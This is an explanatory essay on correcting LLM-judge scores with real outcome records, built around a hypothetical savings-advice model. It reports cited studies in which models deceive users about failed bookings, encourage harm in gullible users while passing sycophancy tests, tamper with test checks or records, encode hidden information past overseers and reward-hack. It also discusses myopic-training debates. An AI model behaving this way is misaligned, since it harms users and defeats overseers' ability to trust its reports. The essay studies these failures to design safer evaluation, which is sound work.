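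When GPT-5 labelled 5% of the base system's answers (about 250), the corrected scores put 99% of the pairs of systems in the right order. This cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. The comparison uses one set of labels for all five systems and leaves out the checks on each system, which add 10–20% to the cost at first. Across all the sample sizes and shares of labelled answers the researchers tried, the corrected scores ordered an average of 94% of pairs correctly.

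The uncorrected scores already ordered 91% of the pairs correctly, so the correction improved the ranking only slightly. It improved the estimates of each system's quality far more, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95 times in 100, but the uncorrected intervals contained it in none of 50 repetitions. These intervals account for chance but not for a judge that consistently scores too high, so more answers only narrow them around the wrong value.

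Even after the scores were corrected, the intervals still contained the true value only 15–52% of the time when the researchers treated the fitted curve as exact. A curve fitted to a few hundred labels is uncertain, and in one analysis with 5% of answers labelled, this uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance. Coverage reached about 95% once the researchers refitted the curve to many random resamples of the data and added back the average error on held-out labels. These coverage figures exclude the deliberately unhelpful system.

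Unlike real outcomes, GPT-5's ratings arrive immediately, are never missing, and depend only on the text the cheap judge reads. A client's satisfaction after a year depends on much that isn't in the text. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the statistical method works, but they don't show that 250 real outcomes would be enough. For a yes-or-no outcome, 250 cases give a standard error of about 0.03 if no replies are missing.

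### When the policy changes

A correction fitted to one system can be badly wrong for another. Landesberg and Narayan fitted their curve to the base system's answers, then checked it against a sample of GPT-5 labels for each of the other systems. It held for three of them but overrated the unhelpful system by 0.31, even though the prompts were identical and only the kind of answer had changed. The order was still right, with the unhelpful system ranked last.

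The savings firm can have the same problem after each round of training. Its correction for a score of 0.70 is based on how clients fared after last year's answers with that score. If the new model gets 0.70 with a different kind of answer, the old correction may not apply.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading a shared correction can be. It examines the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from medical testing. If a judge passes 80% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones, and 60% of a model's answers overall, the formula estimates the share of right answers as (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.60. The denominator measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. When it is only 0.10, an error of 0.02 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.20 in the result.

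On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened the estimated gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49), because the judge was much worse at separating right from wrong answers for Gemma (0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). A method that needs a separate set of labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

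A change of task causes similar problems. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested 1,176 transfers of a correction from one kind of task to another, such as from mathematics to summarization. A two-number correction fitted to the old task did harm in 34% of cases, while a one-number correction fitted to just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. They also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task from unlabelled answers alone without assumptions about how scores relate to correctness on that task. In *SCOPE* (2026), researchers set a threshold on an easier benchmark to keep a judge's error rate at 10%, but the rate reached as much as 20% when they used the same threshold on a harder benchmark.

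The developer therefore needs some fresh outcomes from every new policy. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy to check whether an old correction still holds. With yes-or-no outcomes, the check needs about 200 labels for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.10. It tests only the average, so it can miss errors that cancel, such as those on plain and pressing advice.

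### When the outcome takes a year

Fresh outcomes are the hardest thing to get when each takes a year. If the firm replaces its model every month, today's satisfaction reports can only be used to check the model from twelve versions ago. The reports may also reflect later versions, because a client who asked for advice in January may have followed different advice from those versions by December.

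Companies that test changes to websites and apps have the same problem, and many rely on early signals. A *surrogate index* is a prediction of the late outcome from several early ones. The savings firm could learn from past clients how behaviour in the first month, such as complaints or withdrawals, predicts satisfaction after a year, and then use this to predict the satisfaction of its newest model's clients.

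*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the standard method. First, the groups that get different versions must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early signals must capture every way the version affects the late outcome. Third, the early signals must relate to the late outcome in the same way for new clients as for old ones, which is the problem of transfer again.

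The second assumption is hard to defend for advice. A risky investment plan may look fine for eleven months and then fail, and nothing the client does in the first month will reveal that failure. Early signals can even move in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome. Enthusiastic users click more and stay longer, so a model trained on past data will predict higher retention when clicks rise. But a change can increase short-term engagement while reducing long-term retention, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains.

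Early signals nevertheless do well in many business tests. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers used early signals to predict the effect on 18-month revenue, and their prediction soon became indistinguishable from the effect they later measured. Choosing whom to target by that prediction also worked better than optimizing revenue over the first one to six months, which didn't detectably beat the existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) concludes from 200 tests at Netflix that shorter trials are probably worth the loss in reliability because they let a company run more tests.

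*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts who met to compare experience from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes rarely help at first and harm later, or the reverse. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of tests. But two months is a short time for savings advice, and the exceptions to this pattern include changes to content quality. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

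The experts agreed that a company can't validate early signals without running at least some long experiments. The savings firm could keep a random group of clients on one version for a full year. The results would come too late to correct the reviewer's scores for that version, but they would show whether the first-month signals had predicted them. Even a collection of such experiments would probably include few long-run results for the changes that did the most harm, because companies usually stop a test early when it is clearly going badly.

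## What if the recorded outcome was itself produced by manipulation?

The calculations so far treat the outcome record as the truth. A larger audit gives the firm a better estimate of the satisfaction rate. But if pressure produced the satisfaction, more data makes the firm more confident in the wrong correction.

In the savings example, the auditor assumes the reviewer scored pressing advice too low and raises the score from 0.50 to 0.75, the share of satisfied clients. Only 40% of the clients who received pressing advice are better off, so a score that was 0.10 too high is now 0.35 too high. For plain advice, the same procedure correctly lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.60. An auditor who has only the reports can't tell the two situations apart, because successful manipulation looks the same as good advice that the reviewer underrated. The corrected reviewer, who will train the next policy,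 now ranks pressing advice first.

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The company put the users' reports above the testers' judgment and launched the update, then withdrew it three days later, as FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) recounts. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward itself, according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, so the flattery didn't come from a mistaken audit.

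### How a good record can mislead

A favourable record can mislead because the client is mistaken, the measurement is false, or the result is real but the system got it by unacceptable means.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude rated their conversations. An AI classifier flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted against their own values, but the classifier often recognised those cases because the users expressed regret. It seems that ratings fall when people notice the harm, and that many people don't notice it. The data can't show that the distortion caused the high ratings, since nobody knows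 how the same users would have rated a different reply.

An AI system can tamper with the measurement without fooling the client. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites studies of real cases in software, in which AI agents disabled checks in test code or falsified intermediate metrics. A savings adviser with write access to the customer database could mark complaints as resolved.

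A record can also be accurate when manipulation produced the outcome. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. If the same thing happened at a real company, its sales figures would still be correct. Similarly, a savings adviser might persuade a client to talk an elderly parent into signing over a house. The client would be richer, and measuring the client's wealth more accurately would not reveal the problem.

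### What models learn from users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known experiments on this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They rewarded a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, directly for ratings from users simulated by other language models. The experiments therefore didn't test an audit, but they show what kind of behaviour raises such ratings.

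In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The policy learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft in users who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background notes described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. It could also do this when the notes didn't mention gullibility. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

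In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters and made half the users gameable. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when the model was a general chatbot giving advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. When they cast the chatbot as a therapist, larger models no longer tended to exploit users more. But larger models were also better at noticing users whose writing style sought validation, and at exploiting them. A savings client's writing style may therefore reveal that they are easily led, even if they never say so.

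Both studies used simulated users, and Eshuijs and colleagues found that their simulated ratings agreed poorly with those of a second model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, provides some evidence from real users. The chatbot's developers trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, and concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct reward. One reason was that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours flattery.

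### How many swayable people it takes

Suppose that a share ε of clients are swayable: manipulative advice gets them to give a high rating *G*, whatever it did for them. Everyone else reports accurately. Let *W* be the true value of honest advice and *w* the lower true value of manipulative advice. Honest advice then has an average rating of *W*, and manipulative advice has

(1 − ε)*w* + ε*G*.

Gupta (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback*, works out when the second is larger than the first:

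ε > (*W* − *w*)/(*G* − *w*).

In the savings example, *W* is 0.60, *w* is 0.40, and *G* is 1 if every swayable client reports being satisfied. Switching from plain to pressing advice lowers the average rating by 0.20 among accurate clients and raises it by 0.40 among swayable ones. These effects cancel when there are twice as many accurate clients as swayable ones, so the threshold is a swayable share of one third. The 75% satisfaction rate in the savings table corresponds to a swayable share of about 58%, well above the threshold.

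The threshold share of swayable people is lower when the manipulation is milder. If pressing advice left 58 clients in 100 better off, rather than 40, the threshold would be 0.02/0.42, or about 5%.

The firm also can't measure the swayable share once and rely on it, because a policy could raise ε by changing its wording. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), people's compliance on comparable tasks depended on how the model framed its message, and appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects.

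### When the policy chooses whom to press

The formula assumes that a representative mix of clients receives the pressing advice. A policy that can identify swayable clients can press only them and advise the rest plainly. The average rating for pressing advice is then *G*, because all the reports on it come from swayable clients. Since *G* is higher than *W* however few such clients there are, the threshold drops to zero.

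Suppose 2% of the firm's clients are swayable, so that 1,000 of its 50,000 answers are pressing. A random audit of 1,000 answers will include about 20 of these, and all 20 clients will say they are satisfied. If the reviewer's score of 0.50 were right, the chance of that would be about one in a million, so a careful statistician would conclude that the reviewer was wrong.

The policy doesn't have to be good at spotting swayable clients. Suppose it relies on a cue that picks out 90% of them but also 3% of everyone else. It will press 900 swayable clients and 1,470 others, so 38% of the clients it presses will be swayable, which is still above one third.

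Targeting explains the 2% result of Williams and colleagues better than Gupta's account, in which the threshold for the whole population is very low. This is because the policy was given each user's background, and its reward came from the same user who received the reply.

As a defence, Gupta proposes testing every answer on a fresh random panel of simulated consumers. Only 2% of each panel can then be swayed, regardless of whom the policy chose to press, and the threshold returns to one third. Gupta acknowledges that this relies on the simulation being accurate for most people. Real outcomes exist only for the people who received the advice, so nobody can look up how pressing advice would have affected a client who got plain advice. Reweighting the audit can't fill this gap, because it requires every kind of client to have had some chance of receiving each kind of advice.

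### Assigning advice at random

The firm can create the missing records by no longer letting the policy choose which answer some clients receive. For 1,000 clients, it could have the policy write both a plain and a pressing answer, then toss a coin to decide which one to send. If 2% of clients are swayable, about 41% of the pressing group would be satisfied, against 60% of the plain group. With about 500 clients in each group, chance is very unlikely to hide a difference that large.

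Of the 500 clients randomly assigned pressing advice, about 100 would have been better off with the plain version, which a firm would have trouble justifying for pensions. Random assignment also only restores the threshold of one third. The swayable share in the savings table is far above that, so a random test would still favour pressing advice by 0.75 to 0.60.

Randomly assigning clients to versions of the model, as companies usually do, isn't enough. *CharacterFlywheel* describes tests that typically gave the new and old versions 10% of traffic each and compared engagement over a week. Such a test compares the two versions fairly, but a version that presses only swayable users can still do so within its own group. In the savings example with 2% swayable clients, that version would get 60.8% satisfaction, against 60% for an honest one.

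Another option is to hide the client's personal history from the policy in a random share of cases. The advice in those cases would be less tailored to the client, and the policy might still identify easily swayed clients from the way they write.

### Discarding extreme reports

Gupta also recommends a trimmed mean, which drops the same share of ratings from the top and bottom and averages the rest. Suppose all clients rate plain advice 0.60, while 60% rate pressing advice 0.40 and the other 40% rate it 1. Pressing advice has the higher ordinary average, at 0.64. If the firm drops the top and bottom 40% of ratings, the average for pressing advice falls to 0.40 and plain advice ranks higher, at 0.60.

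Trimming doesn't work for yes-or-no reports like the savings firm's. If a share *p* of clients are satisfied, the trimmed mean is (*p* − α)/(1 − 2α), as long as some of both answers remain after trimming. This rises with *p*, so trimming can never rank advice with fewer satisfied clients above advice with more.

Even for graded ratings, the guarantee is weak. Gupta proves that trimming preserves the correct order if ε is below α and the difference in true value exceeds 4α + 2ε/(1 − 2α), plus an allowance for sampling error. For the difference of 0.20 between plain and pressing advice, this guarantee covers swayable shares of up to about 3%, whereas the ordinary average of a representative sample preserves the correct order up to one third. The proof assumes the worst case, and trimming can do much better, as the example with 40% shows. But if the policy presses only swayable clients, no accurate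 reports on pressing advice remain to average. Trimming also discards the lowest ratings, which may come from the few clients whom the advice ruined.

### Using records that the policy can't influence

The firm could look at clients' bank statements, or pay an independent adviser to assess the finances of a sample, instead of asking clients whether they are satisfied. The model can't change a bank statement by praising a client's judgment. If the firm also keeps these records on a system the model can't write to, it avoids much of the risk from both mistaken clients and tampering. But a balance depends heavily on the markets, so the firm needs more cases. A balance also leaves out things clients care about, such as how much risk they can live with.

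Waiting longer before sending the survey is less reliable. *When LLMs Manipulate* reports that some effects of manipulation lasted at least a week, and that people recovered less after repeated exposure. A client who consults the savings adviser every month may be under its influence each time the firm sends a survey.

Delay does help when the facts eventually come out. In the booking experiment, a real traveller would discover that there was no ticket. But if the chatbot had talked the traveller out of the trip, there would be no failed booking to discover. Bank statements have a similar gap, since an audit based on them would count the parent's house as a success.

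### Checking how the result came about

To catch a real gain made by unacceptable means, someone has to look at what the system did. Everitt and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which the reward depends on the entire history of actions and observations. They show that if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, such a reward can be given only for acting that way. They say this is usually impractical, because a designer who knew the right actions could simply program them.

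A more practical approach is to have auditors read a sample of conversations and flag those in which the model pressured the client. The auditors shouldn't know whether the client was satisfied, or the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured will affect their judgment.

The result depends heavily on what the firm does with the flagged cases. If it drops them, 75% of the clients in the remaining pressing conversations are still satisfied, so the correction still goes the wrong way unless the auditors catch nearly everything. If it counts them as failures, the success rate for pressing advice becomes 0.75(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share that the auditors catch, and this rate falls below 0.60 once they catch more than a fifth. Where the policy presses only swayable clients and all of them are satisfied, the auditors have to catch more than two fifths. Both thresholds assume that the auditors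 never flag plain advice.

These figures also assume that the policy doesn't change. Williams and colleagues used a language model to flag harmful conversations during training, and tried both discarding them and using them as negative examples. Neither approach was clearly better. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

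Auditors also can't simply count signs of pressure to estimate how many outcomes the pressure affected. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers nine experiments with 10,101 participants, in which the frequency of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict whether the model changed people's beliefs or behaviour. An auditor can judge from a transcript whether the model's methods were acceptable, but not what the client would have decided without them.

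Reading a thousand conversations at 20 minutes each would also take more than 300 hours. The firm could begin with satisfied clients whose advice the reviewer had scored low, because these cases are either reviewer errors or successful manipulation. It would still need to read a random sample of the rest, because the reviewer may have missed the pressure in those conversations. An auditor with the same blind spots would miss it too, but unlike the reviewer, the auditor can phone the client and ask what they understood about the fees.

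## Can a corrected evaluator teach the policy to manipulate?

The savings firm's model can learn to press clients even though the firm never rewards it for satisfaction reports. If the firm refits the reviewer freely to enough reports, the reviewer's score becomes a forecast of the client's report. Training the model on an accurate forecast favours the same advice as training it on the reports themselves. A more limited correction can prevent this.

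### How the incentive returns

The argument has four steps.

1. The developer refits the evaluator so that its scores come as close as possible to the outcome records. If closeness means a small squared error, the best score for an answer *a* in a situation *x* is E[*Y* | *x*, *a*], the average of the record *Y* over all cases with that situation and answer.
2. With enough records, a flexible evaluator gets close to this average. In the savings example, it gives plain advice 0.60 and pressing advice 0.75.
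3. The policy trains on these scores and learns to give the answer with the highest one.
4. That answer also has the highest average record, so a policy rewarded directly for records would learn to give it too.

After the refit, pressing advice scores well, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. The policy can therefore learn to give such advice even if it does no planning and has no information that satisfaction reports exist.

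Reinforcement learning researchers use this arrangement on purpose. In *actor-critic* methods, a network called the critic learns from results to predict how much reward will follow an action, and the policy, called the actor, trains on the critic's predictions. Training on raw records moves the policy, on average, in the direction

E[*Y* ∇ log π(*a* | *x*)],

where π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives answer *a*, and ∇ log π(*a* | *x*) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes this answer more likely. Replacing each record *Y* with the average E[*Y* | *x*, *a*] leaves the direction unchanged, because all records for the same situation and answer multiply the same term. Only the noise shrinks. Plain advice now earns 0.60 every time, instead of 1 when the client is satisfied and 0 otherwise. A perfectly refitted evaluator therefore removes luck, which was the least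 serious problem with rewarding outcomes, and keeps the incentive to manipulate.

### Three corrections to the savings reviewer

Step 2 assumes that the correction can change the scores of plain and pressing advice independently, but many corrections can't. If the model gives both kinds equally often, the reviewer's average score is 0.60 and the average satisfaction rate is 0.675.

A constant shift adds the difference of 0.075 to every score. A monotone correction, such as isotonic recalibration, can't reverse the order of the scores, so it again gives both kinds of advice the same score, 0.675. A full refit gives each kind its own satisfaction rate. The last two columns show the typical error (the root mean square over the two kinds of advice), first against satisfaction and then against real benefit.

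| Correction | Plain | Pressing | Error against satisfaction | Error against real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Constant shift | 0.775 | 0.575 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Monotone | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Full refit | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The model still learns to give plain advice after the constant shift, but it learns to give pressing advice after the full refit. The more freely the firm corrects the scores, the better they match the reports and the worse they match the real benefit. Choosing a correction by testing it on held-out reports is normally good practice, but a firm that does so here will pick the full refit.

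When the monotone correction gives the two kinds the same score, which one the model favours depends on its existing habits. In the interview on MONA, Filan worried that if training rewarded preparations for reward hacking as much as normal behaviour, a great deal would depend on what the model tends to try first. Lindner replied that the good strategy will usually earn somewhat more, even from a noisy judge. Pooling the scores removes that difference in reward.

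A simple correction can still be unsafe. Linear calibration has only two adjustable numbers, but the formula 1.125 − 0.75 × score turns 0.70 into 0.60 and 0.50 into 0.75, which reverses their order exactly as the full refit does. The firm can prevent this by forbidding a negative slope, and the best fit then turns every score into 0.675.

Monotone corrections can also make an existing mistake worse. Suppose the reviewer misses a subtle kind of pressure and scores it 0.72, slightly above plain advice at 0.70. If 75% of clients are satisfied with the subtle pressure and 60% with plain advice, a monotone correction can match both rates, because the scores already rank the two in the same order. The subtle pressure's lead over plain advice then grows from 0.02 to 0.15.

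### Enough records, enough rounds

The refit also requires enough records of both kinds of advice. If one answer in a hundred is pressing, an audit of 1,000 answers includes about ten of them. The standard error of their satisfaction rate is about 0.14, almost as large as the 0.15 gap in satisfaction between the two kinds. With 500 answers of each kind, the standard error of the gap is about 0.03, so the gap is easy to detect.

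A reviewer who gives low scores to advice that pressures clients therefore offers some protection at first. A model trained on those scores rarely pressures anyone, so the audit has few examples of pressure to learn from. This protection weakens as reports accumulate. Randomly assigning some clients advice that pressures them helps expose a model that targets people who are easily swayed, but it would also supply the missing examples.

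With only two styles, one refit is enough to reverse the ranking. If pressure comes in degrees, the change may take several rounds. The model starts with mild praise, the reports show that mild praise does slightly better, the reviewer's scores for it go up, and the next model praises a little more. Filan describes a similar drift in an admittedly unrealistic story. An AI system that makes chemicals happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and pleased. A reviewer who foresees being pleased rates it well, and each slightly stronger version gets a better rating. Lindner questioned how likely the story is but did not object to how it works.

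A corrected evaluator still differs from a direct reward for outcomes, because it cannot score manipulation higher than honest behavior that looks the same to it. Suppose the model secretly marks complaints as resolved in the client database, and the reviewer sees only the text of the advice. A direct reward for good records would reinforce the tampering. The refitted reviewer would attribute the better records to the advice, so the policy would score no higher for tampering than for giving the same advice honestly. Showing the reviewer everything the model does removes this protection, but the reviewer cannot penalize tampering it does not see.

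### Approval without observed results

The savings reviewer keeps to the letter of MONA's rule that approval should not use an action's actual results, but a full refit defeats the rule's purpose. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer imagines completing the task personally and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI system carries on with the task.
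3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer completes the task in a simulator or in the real environment, and the resulting reward determines the approval.
5. The AI system completes the task in a simulator, and the simulated consequences determine the approval.
6. The AI system completes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates approval from the final reward, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

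The savings reviewer initially predicts usefulness, and adding a constant to all its scores doesn't change that. After a full refit, it ranks advice as ordinary reinforcement learning on satisfaction reports would, even though it scores each piece of advice before the result is known.

Farquhar and colleagues warn of a similar problem with prediction markets. In one of their test tasks, an AI system summarizes loan applications and must leave out the applicant's nationality. Traders might notice that the summary secretly encodes the nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designers would object. The overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. A consequence model that learns from satisfaction reports can likewise lead the savings reviewer to approve a trick without understanding it, because the reviewer sees a forecast of 75% satisfied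 clients and no explanation.

In Filan's analysis, approval is unsafe only when the approver foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but doesn't see what is wrong with the way of getting it. Lindner thinks this is unlikely when people just imagine what will happen, but agrees that a prediction market could cause it. Fitting an evaluator to satisfaction reports makes it much more likely, because the reports record the result but not how the adviser got it.

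### Every approval signal has an equivalent reward

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more general argument against myopic training in 2020. Suppose that *M*(*x*, *a*) is the approval for action *a* in situation *x*. Ngo pointed out that a system trained on total reward will make the same choices if its reward for each action is

*R* = *M*(*x*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*x*′, *a*′),

where *x*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

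For example, suppose an adviser first decides whether to ask about a client's debts, then makes a recommendation. Asking gets an approval of 0.8 and not asking gets 0.5. The best recommendation afterwards gets 0.7 if the adviser asked and 0.6 if it didn't. With γ = 1, the formula gives asking a reward of 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and not asking a reward of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Nothing follows the recommendation, so its reward equals its approval. The totals are 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5, the same as the original approvals, so the adviser makes the same first choice under either kind of training.

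Ngo concluded that training on immediate approval doesn't in itself prevent dangerous long-term behaviour. A participant in the online discussion objected that the formula works for any scores, even random ones, which nobody would expect to teach a system to seek power. That is a fair criticism of the general argument, since an equivalent reward can exist without being dangerous. But it doesn't help the savings firm, which knows after a full refit that the equivalent reward is the satisfaction report.

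Ngo's argument also assumes that the system can't influence the training process. If a system can raise its own later rewards, for example, it has a reason to look for chances to do so when it is trained on total reward, but not when it is myopic.

### Forecasts should not be added up

The subtraction in Ngo's formula is easy to forget, and leaving it out causes a separate problem. Each score is already a forecast of the final result, so a firm that adds up the scores over a conversation counts that result again with every message. An adviser who settles a client's question in two messages, each scored 0.9, gets a total of 1.8, while one who keeps the client undecided for ten messages, each scored 0.7, gets 7.

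*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can go in an environment with just three states. The common state gives no reward, and the system takes a long time on average to leave it. The system then moves to a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1 per step and from which it can reach the goal. The goal gives a large reward *M* and sends the system back to the common state.

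Suppose *M* is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A system that keeps cycling through the states earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the developer mistakenly sets the reward for the stepping stone at 5 instead of −1, because it leads to good outcomes. Under this reward, waiting there earns 5 per step, while cycling earns only about 1.03. The system therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

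Even a slight confusion of this kind can make the system end up on the stepping stone. Marklund and colleagues consider rewards that equal, apart from scale and a constant, (1 − β)*r* + β*V*, where *r* is the true reward of a state and *V* is its value, a measure of the future reward it leads to. They prove that the system ends up there for any fixed β above zero if *M* is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough.

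The confusion can arise without any outcome records. People often choose between two steps by where each one leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from such choices can then recover the value of each state instead of its reward. They also discuss an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Their hypothetical AI therapist is closer to the savings adviser. The therapist repeatedly gets a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion briefly, earning reward each time, but never cures the patient.

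The firm can avoid this with myopic training, which trains the model on each message's own score. It could also reward only the *advantage*, which is how an action compares with the best one available. Ten messages that keep a client undecided would then earn nothing extra. According to Marklund and colleagues, earlier work found that the exact advantage preserves the best policies, but that systems trained on a learned approximation did poorly in several environments. Neither remedy makes pressing advice less attractive after a full refit, because it gets the higher score in a single message.

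### Is human approval safer than a reward?

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted that perfect approval could be turned into a perfect reward. But Shah argued that a small mistake in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while a small mistake in human approval seldom does. Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which the program earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A person who had to approve each move would not have let it go in circles.

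Ngo replied that to train a highly capable system, the supervisor has to predict what each action will lead to and judge how good that is, which amounts to calculating a reward in their head. Filan retells Ngo's example of an AI system that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The reviewer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. The reviewer gives the first paragraph a good rating, whether the propaganda wins them over or they see only that the book will sell.

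Shah thought people mostly judge by habits and rules of thumb. For instance, most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, probably without working out the consequences first. Ngo and Shah agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. Shah conceded that an overseer less intelligent than the system would probably have to focus on consequences, but thought the overseer could plausibly be more intelligent than the system.

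Who is right about people makes little difference for a refitted evaluator. The savings reviewer may begin with a rule of thumb against pressure, but a full refit replaces that rule with a forecast of only the consequences that appear in the satisfaction reports.

Shah also suggested that a supervisor could watch how a whole series of actions turns out and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo answered that if the series misleads the supervisor about the result, the supervisor will approve every step in it. Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over a given number of steps shouldn't let that many steps pass before judging. The savings firm waits a year, although what it learns affects only later scores.

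Another participant saw merit in both positions. A berry-collecting robot that depends on human approval gains nothing by building something that will later fool its judge, because the judge won't approve of building it. But this protection disappears if the robot learns from scores that imitate a system that pursues results, because those scores will be high for any action that leads to better results later. A fully refitted reviewer gives such scores.

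Lindner replies to Ngo that a myopically trained system could in theory carry out a long manipulative plan, but that training is much less likely to produce one because it reinforces the early steps only if they look good themselves. This is a reasonable defence against long plans, but pressing advice takes a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't solve single-step reward hacking.

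### Trusting what worked before

Paul Christiano, who proposed the random-labelling scheme, discussed a related problem online with Wei Dai. Dai had assumed that an overseer would approve an action only after foreseeing its good consequences. Christiano pointed out that people often expect an action to work because similar actions have worked before. Christiano considers this kind of reasoning too important to give up, but it brings the risk back even if the overseer never sees that action's result.

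Dai answered with an example that involves no AI system. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries various ways to protect the network, and one of them happens to make the detector miss attacks. The detector's record makes that method look successful, so the person uses it much more. Dai asked why the risk should be special to overseeing an AI system, when people who make their own decisions can face it too.

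Dai is right that this is an ordinary human mistake, but training makes it much more likely. If one protective measure in a thousand fools the detector, a person who tries twenty has about a 2% chance of finding one. A training run that samples 100,000 will find about a hundred and reinforce them all. Reinforcement learning is a very powerful search, and Christiano said earlier in the discussion that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why they work, unless they get lucky or use such a search.

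### Admitting only corrections that a person endorses

One defence is to have a person review the corrections from the audit and admit only those they understand and endorse. In the savings example, the proposed corrections lower the score for plain advice from 0.70 to 0.60 and raise the score for pressing advice from 0.50 to 0.75. The person reads some of the conversations and finds that clients who got plain advice often misunderstood how long their money would be tied up, so they accept the lower score. They reject the higher score because clients who got pressing advice were satisfied only after the model had flattered them and played down the fees. The resulting scores of 0.60 and 0.50 still rank plain advice higher, and their typical error against real benefit falls from 0.10 to 0.07.

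This depends on the person recognizing what they are endorsing. Someone might read the same conversations, decide that clients like a warm tone, and add 0.15 for warmth. If the reviewer still marks pressure down, the bonus does little harm, because plain advice can be warm too. Warm plain advice would score 0.75, and warm advice that pressures the client would score 0.65. Endorsing "reassures the client about fees" would be worse, because the easiest way to reassure a client is to leave some fees out.

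This defence suits a rubric or a short list of adjustments, which a person can read directly. If the evaluator is a retrained network, a person can only compare its scores on examples before and after retraining, and may not think to test the examples that matter.

"Understand" is also hard to define. Christiano noted that any action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that they don't, so there is no clear class of fully understood actions to allow. Asking the AI system to explain itself helps only partly, because the overseer may need help to see why an action is bad, and the system may have learned from patterns too complicated to explain.

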